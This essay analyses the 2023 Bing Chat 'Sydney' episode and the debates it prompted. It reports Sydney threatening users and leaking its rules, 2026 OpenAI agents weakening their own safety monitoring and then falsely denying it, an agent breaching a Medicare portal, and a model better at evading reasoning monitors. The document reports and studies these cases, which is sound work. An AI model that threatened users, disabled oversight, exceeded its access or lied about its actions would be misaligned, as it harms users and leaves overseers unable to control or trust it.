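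The chatbot also became much less talkative. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that it answered "Who is Sydney?" and even "How are you?" by saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

Four days later, on 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that the company planned to raise the daily limit to 100 soon and to stop counting ordinary searches towards the total. Microsoft was also adding a choice of three tones: Precise for short, search-focused answers, Creative for longer and chattier ones, and Balanced in between. Parakhin said the team had found it easy to make Bing either interesting or well grounded in facts, but "super-hard" to make it both. By 1 March about 90% of users had the tone setting.

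When someone described the cap as a fix of a sort, he replied, "Not the best way—just the fastest." He said most conversations lasted one to three turns, so Microsoft had only recently discovered the drift in long ones, and that this showed why it had to work with real users and not just in the lab. He also polled his followers on whether to move to 6 and 60. Of the 64 who voted, 94% wanted more than that. But in longer sessions the model got confused when people switched topics, and detecting the switch would take an extra call to a model for which Microsoft was already short of capacity.

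The usage figures make the cap look like a sensible product decision, but they are less informative about safety. Five turns is only a third of the length at which Microsoft had found problems, so the company was either leaving a wide margin or not very sure of the threshold. Even 1% of chats is a large number for a product that Microsoft wanted everyone to use.

On LessWrong, janus had already called the first-week review "utterly, mindbogglingly insane". The review discussed things like live sports scores and came closest to mentioning the threats in its passage about tone. The judgment was harsh, but "a style we didn't intend" is a very mild description of a chatbot that tells people they are its enemies.

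Gwern called shortening the chats a "crude hack". In terms of the bound, Microsoft was reducing T but not ε. The cap would make the failures rarer and less visible without changing the model that produced them. Some forum users worried that everyone would then think the problem was solved, and Karnofsky gave a related warning about false reassurance. Gwern had not changed his mind by August 2024, when he wrote in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that none of the patches had "fixed any fundamental issues".

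This criticism seems right for the first two weeks, since Microsoft announced no change to the model itself. It is less fair after that, because the new modes came with differently trained models, so by March Microsoft was working on the cause as well as the symptom.

### The search loop

Bing Chat was also unusual because it could read about itself. If someone asked about Sydney, it could search the web and find the most alarming screenshots, because people shared those and journalists wrote about them. A description of an angry Sydney in the search results made an angry reply more likely, and the user might post that reply where the next search could find it. Search engines had once taken weeks or months to pick up new pages, but by then they picked up social media posts within hours, so this loop could repeat quickly.

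Gwern thought this was the first public case of a powerful language model with live access to such a search engine. A commenter objected that BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, could already search the web. Gwern found that BlenderBot used Mojeek, a small search engine that returned mostly old pages. BlenderBot was therefore unlikely to find recent news about a chatbot, and when asked about "Microsoft Sydney", it described it as a place.

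Von Hagen's case is the clearest example of search results contributing to Bing Chat's hostility, because the hostility began when the search turned up his tweet. The case of the user who asked for a translation of a hostile exchange is less certain. Bing Chat may have found the original posts, but the exchange the user gave it could have been enough to provoke hostility without any search.

Bing Chat soon began retrieving comments by Gwern and janus, who were studying it. Gwern warned readers not to trust its answers about itself after 16 February, since "writing about 'Sydney' changes Sydney." Another commenter reported that once Bing Chat had read about the Waluigi effect, it could write prompts to bring out its own rebellious side. In one case it leaked some of its rules while doing so.

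The loop is therefore a good explanation of why the character became so stable and so easy to bring out in the second half of February. It can't explain where the character came from, because Pope's logs are older than the coverage and a search for cinema times would not normally return posts about Sydney.

### Sydney in later models

Gwern also expected Sydney to outlast Bing Chat, because the web now contained plenty of descriptions of Sydney for new models to learn from. He wrote that Sydney was now as real to a language model as President Biden or the Easter Bunny. Even if Microsoft deleted the name from its own data, other companies would still collect the articles and tweets about Sydney.

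In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he argued that this was happening. People had reported manipulative or threatening characters like Sydney in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot. The most striking examples came from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. That fitted his theory, because the model was large and recent and had no fine-tuning to hide the character. He predicted that Llama 4 would have a stronger Sydney, because it would also learn from images and much of the original text existed only as screenshots.

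These reports are anecdotes, and they mix two claims. One is that a large base model can play Sydney when someone asks for it by name, which is hardly surprising, since it can play any well-known character. The other, that models slip into the role on their own, would matter much more if true. Gwern expected the character to be strong but difficult to bring out in the fine-tuned commercial models, and expected sceptics to then say the user's prompt had created it. He may be right, but this also makes the prediction hard to test. Another LessWrong commenter believed that later models had inherited Sydney's dislike of security researchers and had lost it by 2026, but wasn't confident.

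A broader worry is that all writing about dangerous AI teaches models to be dangerous. One LessWrong user half-jokingly called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another, Vaniver, replied that the outcome might instead be "overdetermined", meaning that stories about AI risk might make models risky sooner, but models would eventually become risky without them. The first user thought the effect was probably tiny, but would not have been surprised if the stereotype of the mischievous AI had caused some of Bing Chat's behaviour.

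Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text directly. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, with one aligned and one misaligned option. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

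| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

So training text about AI does affect how models predict an AI will act. But adding text about bad AI, the case closest to the Sydney worry, had only a small effect. The effect disappeared in scenarios that the documents didn't cover, and after fine-tuning, the model trained on that text did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did find a lasting increase in some variants where the bad examples came late in training. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 50%, so the difference between 45% and 51% may not mean much.

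The study doesn't settle the argument between prophecy and overdetermination. The filtered model still chose the misaligned option fairly often, as Vaniver might have expected, but a weak model that is partly guessing would do that too. The study also didn't test Gwern's claim that a model can pick up one particular, famous character. The most useful result for his problem is in the last row of the table, where adding good examples worked much better than removing the discussion of AI. Developers can add good examples even though nobody can now remove Sydney from the web.

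## What Sydney's threats showed about misalignment and AI risk

People who explained Sydney's hostility through its training or its search results mostly assumed that the hostility was a failure of alignment. But John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Hubinger's post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that it was probably a mistake to attribute misalignment to the post's examples.

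### Threats as hallucinations

Language models hallucinate, meaning they write fluent statements with no basis in reality. Wentworth thought a threat could be a hallucination. A model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without internally representing you or any way of killing you. Sydney told von Hagen that its rules mattered more than not harming him. In Wentworth's view, this didn't imply that Sydney would harm him to protect its rules, or even that it had rules, though it did have some in its system prompt. Wentworth would have accepted a piece of text as evidence if it had got someone killed, or if the model had at least optimised it to do so.

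One commenter objected that people who mean to kill you seldom say so. Another replied that people who don't mean to kill you say so far less often, and that the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. If would-be killers are 1,000 times as likely as other people to make the threat, hearing it multiplies the odds that you are facing one by 1,000, however low those odds were before. This reasoning is sound for strangers, but it may not hold for a language model, which is trained on many stories about villains and can produce a villain's lines much as an actor does. A model with no plans might write the same threat whenever a conversation started to resemble a thriller, in which case the ratio would be close to 1.

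One user proposed a test in which the user would tell Bing Chat at the outset that reading a certain film star's name would put their life in danger, and then bring up prompt injection, which tended to make it angry. If it avoided the name before the provocation and used it afterwards, it would have acted on its malice rather than only expressing it. Another user tried about five conversations roughly like this. In most of them Bing Chat got annoyed, and sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. The result slightly favours Wentworth's view, although five conversations is very few and ending them left Bing Chat little opportunity to do anything worse.

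### Which kind of misalignment?

A different commenter suggested calling an AI misaligned when it does things its designers explicitly tried to prevent. Wentworth agreed completely that Bing Chat was misaligned in this sense, but he didn't think Hubinger's examples looked chosen on that basis. Hubinger replied that he had used exactly this criterion. He said that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted something else, and that his post was about how badly they had done the fine-tuning.

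Wentworth then advised him to use fewer examples that were so easily misinterpreted. Readers voted this comment down, though one thought it was clearly right even if the post did show misalignment. Wentworth's side also argued that a false statement could be worse for Microsoft than a threat, because someone might believe it, suffer a loss and sue. The other side replied that one can always think of a worse failure, and that the threats were bad enough.

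Hubinger's definition is enough to support his main conclusion, because Microsoft presumably wanted a polite search assistant and sometimes got an abusive one, whatever was going on inside the model. Concluding that Sydney had hostile goals requires evidence about its goals, and Wentworth was right that screenshots of threats provide very little.

Hubinger's "scary hypothesis" about agentic failures falls somewhere in between. If Sydney was only continuing a familiar kind of story, it is less clear why a more capable model would be harder to steer away from it.

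### When the text drives actions

Adam Scholl, another commenter, would have bet fairly strongly that Bing Chat's threats had no threatening intent behind them. But he thought Wentworth was overconfident in saying that they did not "at all imply" it. Scholl knew of no principled way to distinguish hallucination from planning towards a goal, and had the impression that nobody else did either. "Hallucination" was also poorly defined, so using it to dismiss the threats meant claiming to know more about how the model worked internally than anyone did.

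Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, worried that a model like Sydney could cause harm whatever its intent. He expected developers to put such models inside larger systems, such as descendants of SayCan, a Google project in which a language model chooses a robot's next steps. The model writes a plan and breaks it into smaller steps, and a separate system turns those steps into movements. If the plan includes killing someone, the robot may try to do it, even if the model was only playing a part when it wrote the plan.

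Another commenter imagined a future GPT-6 that could send requests over the internet and had just written that it was thinking about ways to kill you. Even if the threat were only role-play, it would now be part of the text the model was continuing, so the model's next requests might act on it.

AI agents have since misbehaved in ways that bear on these arguments. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In June 2026 one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely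 denied doing so.

Miles was right that a text-producing system can do real damage once someone connects it to tools. The monitoring cases are less clearly examples of a model carrying out a plan it had role-played. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. That is close to Scholl's position in 2023, except that the developer now had to explain something the model had actually done. The false denial also extends Wentworth's argument, because if a model's threats are poor evidence of what it will do, its reassurances are poor evidence too.

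Miles thought a plot written in plain language would be very easy to catch, since a second model could read the first one's reasoning and look for anything bad. He expected this to become unreliable as models became more capable, and feared companies might not do it at all because it would roughly double the computing cost. In November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's finding that its new GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

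One LessWrong commenter concluded from Sydney that developers should give their characters the personality of good, emotionally stable people. On Miles's argument, this is more than a question of product design, because the character's temperament can matter a great deal whether or not the underlying model has goals of its own.

### Karnofsky's yes and no

Karnofsky wrote his post after Mowshowitz published his list on 21 February. Karnofsky asked whether Bing Chat showed the first signs of the risks he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no".

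Karnofsky's main worry was that an AI might develop its own goals through ambitious trial and error, but he thought the way Microsoft had probably trained Bing Chat left little room for this. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, though he added that this could be dangerous too. He found Gwern's explanation for the difference from ChatGPT the most plausible, so he thought the fix might be straightforward. He also wrote that Bing Chat did not "even remotely" seem to pose a risk of global catastrophe.

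The case for "yes" was about the companies, which were racing to build bigger and bigger "digital brains" with very little idea of what went on inside them. A developer trains a model and only then finds out whether it is good at maths, or polite, or hostile. If it is hostile, people have to speculate about why. Karnofsky guessed that such systems would eventually be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity if they turned against it, and that companies might rush them to customers in the same way.

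This is a good argument, but it depends only partly on Sydney's behaviour, since the inner workings of a charming Bing Chat would have been just as mysterious. Karnofsky used Sydney as an illustration because its behaviour made people's ignorance of those workings visible. He may also have slightly overstated the mystery, since OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Neither company shared much of what it knew, though. A later commenter on Mowshowitz's *AI #1* found it "infuriating" that Microsoft and OpenAI had still not explained what went wrong. The commenter thought Bing Chat would have made a great "model organism" of misalignment, meaning a system researchers study because it has the fault they want to understand.

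Karnofsky also predicted that Bing Chat would act less weird over time, and that this "might even provide false reassurance." It did act less weird within weeks, but whether that gave false reassurance is harder to check. A commenter on Hubinger's post worried more specifically that Microsoft would invest just enough in alignment to prevent the visible failures and do nothing about less visible ones that might be deadlier. OpenAI's 2026 cases make this worry look reasonable, because an agent can be perfectly civil while it weakens the monitoring.

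On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, one reader replied that companies with a "move fast and break things" philosophy were almost guaranteed to produce a spectacular failure. But the reader doubted that lost productivity alone would slow these companies down, since nobody had slowed down social media algorithms even though they had arguably contributed to deaths by radicalising people.

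### Was Sydney a fire alarm?

On 17 February a LessWrong user posted *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. Yudkowsky had used "fire alarm" to mean a signal that would make it acceptable to react to the danger from AI, and had argued that no such signal would come. The user joked about having no status to lose, and so volunteered to panic first, hoping more respectable people would follow.

The author's case rested partly on Bing Chat's intelligence. It had answered a tricky question that ChatGPT got wrong, and the author thought nobody could simply have looked up the answer. Sydney also seemed naive and emotional, like a child, and people lower their guard around children. The author suspected that this made the character an excellent front for a sophisticated manipulator, and that the model might be playing the part on purpose. The author also saw Microsoft's decision to cut conversations short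 as a bad sign, because it suggested that the company had no better way to control the model.

The main reply was that Bing Chat was scary, but in expected ways. It was about as intelligent as one would expect of GPT-4. GPT-3 could simulate equally nasty characters, so this one was news only because Microsoft and OpenAI had released a product in which it was so dominant. Connecting Bing Chat to the internet was "obviously stupid". The release showed that the companies were more careless than one might have hoped, which the ease of breaking ChatGPT had largely shown already, but it revealed little about AI.

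The author pointed to the user who had asked for a translation, because Bing Chat had apparently searched for the source without being asked and then refused. The sceptic answered that Bing ran searches for most prompts and that an older GPT-3 model would refuse a similar request. A better argument against the manipulation theory was that users could still get Bing Chat to play quite different characters, some of which made far less effort to be liked. If the model had chosen Sydney as a disguise, it would probably not have dropped the character so readily.

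Another commenter objected that GPT-4 could have fallen short of the trend, so the fact that it hadn't was a reason to worry more. The sceptic accepted this but thought the effect "borderline trivial". The size of the effect depends on what you expected. Suppose you think two theories are equally likely, one on which bigger models keep improving for years and one on which the improvement soon stops. If GPT-4 still had a 90% chance of being as good as it was under the second theory, its success should raise your confidence in the first from 50% to only about 53%. If that chance was 20%, your confidence should rise to 83%. So a newcomer and someone who had followed the field for years could look at the same chatbot and reasonably be alarmed to different degrees. The sceptic later said much the same and admitted overstating the original point.

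A self-described layman in the comments had expected advanced AI around 2050. ChatGPT moved that estimate to the 2020s, and Sydney moved it to the next five years. The post's author thought that extrapolating even one year ahead put the world on the verge of superintelligence. The sceptic disagreed at the time and was right, and the layman's guess has held up much better than the author's.

The sceptic also made the practical objection that a warning should direct people to the right danger, and a rude chatbot could easily persuade them that the problem was rudeness. Another user replied that there had been warnings for years and that Bing was when many people finally noticed.

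### Publicise it, withdraw it or keep testing

Some users wanted immediate action, and wrote posts such as *Petition—Unplug The Evil AI Right Now*, *We should be signal-boosting anti Bing chat content* and, on the Alignment Forum's *Microsoft Bing / Sydney* page, *Why not just boycott LLMs?* The petition went up on the same day as Hubinger's post and ended with a score of -40, while the fire alarm post reached 113. LessWrong's readers were evidently willing to hear that Sydney was alarming, but not to support a petition about an evil AI. *I Am Scared of Posting Negative Takes About Bing's AI* did better than the petition, with a score of 63.

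One participant in *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it "really good for failures to happen publicly". Siebe Rozendal was confused that Microsoft hadn't withdrawn the product by 18 February. Rozendal also worried about "secondary releases", in which a careful company's rival releases a highly imperfect model just to have a chance, pushing the careful company to take more risks.

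The argument for publicity was that Bing Chat threatened people and tried to seduce them but couldn't yet do much harm, so people could safely learn from it what a more capable system might do. Another commenter in *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* imagined that people might instead remember misaligned AI as that thing with Bing Chat, which somebody had shut down. Microsoft hadn't shut it down, but people could get much the same impression from a chatbot that had stopped making threats.

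Pope wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to explain how they had trained and tested the system and why they had thought it was at all ready for release. lc answered that it was obviously ready in the sense that most software is, because people found it useful and it posed minimal risk of accidents. The reply was that a search product that quite often lied to its users and insulted them was a bad idea from Microsoft's own point of view, even if it was no threat to humanity, and that the companies had perhaps understood the problem and chosen a limited test for that reason, but this seemed unlikely. lc didn't see why it was unlikely, since closed tests exist precisely for products that are useful but need a small group of people to try them and report back.

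lc was right about what such tests are for, and this one did reveal the problem before Microsoft opened the product to everyone. It is much less clear that Microsoft had planned it that way. Parakhin called the hostility a surprise, yet Pope's logs show users encountering it in November. A test works only if somebody reads the results.

### Can there be a warning shot?

Pope had also said that Bing Chat could be a "warning shot" about the practices that lead a company to misjudge the safety of its AI. By 2024 Gwern thought the idea of a warning shot was confused. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot hasn't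 committed to anything, because they will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them that the risk is serious.

Gwern thought that real warning shots would look amateurish and even adorable, as when a small child coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because they know almost all children grow up into decent people, but nobody has that assurance about AI. His example was the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had described his young children's hopeless attempt to trick him at hide-and-seek and concluded that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, we would see it coming from far away.

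People also get used to near misses. Investigators of a plane crash or a factory explosion often find many earlier faults that people had ignored because nothing bad followed. Gwern thought this had happened with Sydney, whose threats became memes and songs.

His critics tried to defend the idea with clearer definitions. One said that a dangerous AI must be both misaligned and capable of causing harm, and that because misalignment was already known, the warning would come when a system first showed the capability too. Another compared the warning to a gunman who fails to kill you only because he misses. Sydney met neither definition, because it had no means of carrying out its threats.

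Others offered historical examples, including Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. Gwern replied that people recognise such cases only in retrospect. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, while at least eight more serious nuclear accidents drew less of a reaction or none. Three Mile Island did change public opinion, so harmless events can work as warnings, but Gwern's argument shows that nobody should count on the next one to do so.

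One way to avoid this circularity is to name the evidence in advance. When someone asked the sceptic in the fire alarm discussion what would show that artificial general intelligence had arrived, the sceptic described a model that could simulate a deceptive character capable of long-term planning, and that did something dangerous entirely on its own, such as copying itself to a private server it controlled. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested educating people first so that they would recognise a small disaster for what it was.

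The Medicare breach is a partial counterexample to Gwern's view. Australia's prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules. That is roughly how people are supposed to respond to a warning shot, although the agent had done much more than talk.

### LessWrong's later verdict

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on which older posts have held up. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that users wrote 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662 of them, and that 408 people voted. Hubinger's post came 65th (it is listed as number 64 because the list starts at 0), outside the 50 that the site displays as the year's best.

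One reader had praised Hubinger's post as important and "reasonably timeless" because it gave a vivid example of a major corporation releasing a misaligned AI despite presumably making some attempt to align it. That praise relies on Hubinger's definition of misalignment, and would still hold if Wentworth was right about every threat on the list.
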